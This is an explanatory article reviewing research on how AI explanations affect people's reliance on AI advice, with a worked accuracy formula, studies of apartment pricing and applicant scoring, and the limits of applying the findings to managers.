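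| Invented example, 100 decisions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 80 times: recommendations followed | 85 | 91 |
| AI right 80 times: correct final decisions | 83 | 83 |
| AI right 88 times: recommendations followed | 86 | 92 |
| AI right 88 times: correct final decisions | 86 | 88 |

With the first AI, adherence rises by six points and accuracy doesn't change. The second AI is better than the manager and is right in 16 of the 24 disagreements. The same explanation, with the same effect on her willingness to give way, now adds two correct decisions. For yes-or-no decisions the general rule is

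$$\text{change in accuracy} = d \times (\text{AI's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy})$$

where *d* is the rise in the share of disagreements in which the person gives way, and is the same for right and wrong advice. In the second case, this is 0.25 × (88 − 80) = 2 points.

An explanation that doesn't help people recognize when the AI is wrong will therefore still improve their decisions if the AI is better than they are, and worsen them if it is worse. This may account for part of the small average gain in the meta-analyses. To find out whether its explanations help managers tell good recommendations from bad ones, a firm has to record separately how often managers follow each kind.

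Later experiments, like that of Marusich and colleagues, have mostly found that explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people had learned to tell them apart. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people an AI's answer to a puzzle and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

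### Clear and black-box versions of one model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports 2018 experiments in which people who could see inside a model were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The averages of Schemmer and Haag do not include these experiments because participants estimated prices instead of choosing between fixed answers.

Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model's large mistakes were on two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which it priced far too high.

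Two follow-up experiments suggest why people with a clear model overlooked this. In one, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, participants saw a note saying that the apartments were unusual, and the difference between the clear and black-box groups almost disappeared. The clear model seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. Ordering software could similarly flag a week that combines a promotion with a public holiday, whether or not it shows how it calculates its forecast.

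### Two experiments from 2026

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied cases where someone gives up a correct judgment to follow an AI's wrong advice, a mistake that overall accuracy can hide. They call this a negative consultation. In a positive consultation, correct advice replaces a wrong judgment. Their 200 online participants sorted items by price with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had influenced its recommendation.

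Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

The researchers randomised the explanation but not people's beliefs about trust and responsibility, so the links from those beliefs to mistakes are correlations. Someone inclined to defer to software might both trust it more and abandon correct judgments more often. The shift in responsibility may also be weaker at work, where a manager has to answer for the result.

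In most of these experiments, people either accept or reject an answer, but a manager can also adjust a rating part of the way towards an algorithm's score. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (February 2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this at Saarland University. The 218 participants, recruited for their interest in personnel selection, rated six job applicants using CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

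Participants adjusted the inaccurate scores more than the accurate ones, so they noticed that something was wrong. Those who saw explanations adjusted the inaccurate scores less, while explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. Suppose an applicant deserves 80 points and the algorithm gives her 48. A recruiter without an explanation might raise the score to 70, while one who has read plausible reasons for the 48 might raise it only to 62. Both have overridden the algorithm, so a firm that counted only overrides would miss that the explanation lowered the applicant's final score by 8 points.

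The explanations in Hunsicker and colleagues' study apparently made the low scores more convincing. The researchers had expected them to make errors more obvious by drawing attention to conflicts with the CV. All the incorrect scores were too low, and people might react differently to scores that are too high.

### How well the averages fit managers

Few participants in these experiments were managers and many were online workers or students. The evidence on whether this matters is inconsistent. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in their 2026 analysis online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Haag couldn't test whether AI literacy or the accuracy of the AI mattered, because most studies didn't report suitable measures.

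The averages also leave out many of the decisions managers make. Haag and Schemmer included only tasks with a fixed set of answers, which excludes most forecasts, order quantities and prices. Schemmer and colleagues found that explained advice improved on unaided decisions by 0.72 when people worked with text, but by only 0.01 when they worked with tables of data, as managers often do. But seven of the eight results for tables were about the behaviour of criminal defendants, so they may not apply to sales figures.

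Most of the tasks were short. People took about 17 seconds to judge each review in Bansal's experiment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants made 15 predictions about students and spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. When the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, 87% of the participants who saw it failed to follow it, but the AI had agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Experiments this short can't show whether a store manager who uses the same ordering software for two years is more likely to learn from its explanations where it tends to fail or to stop reading them after a month.
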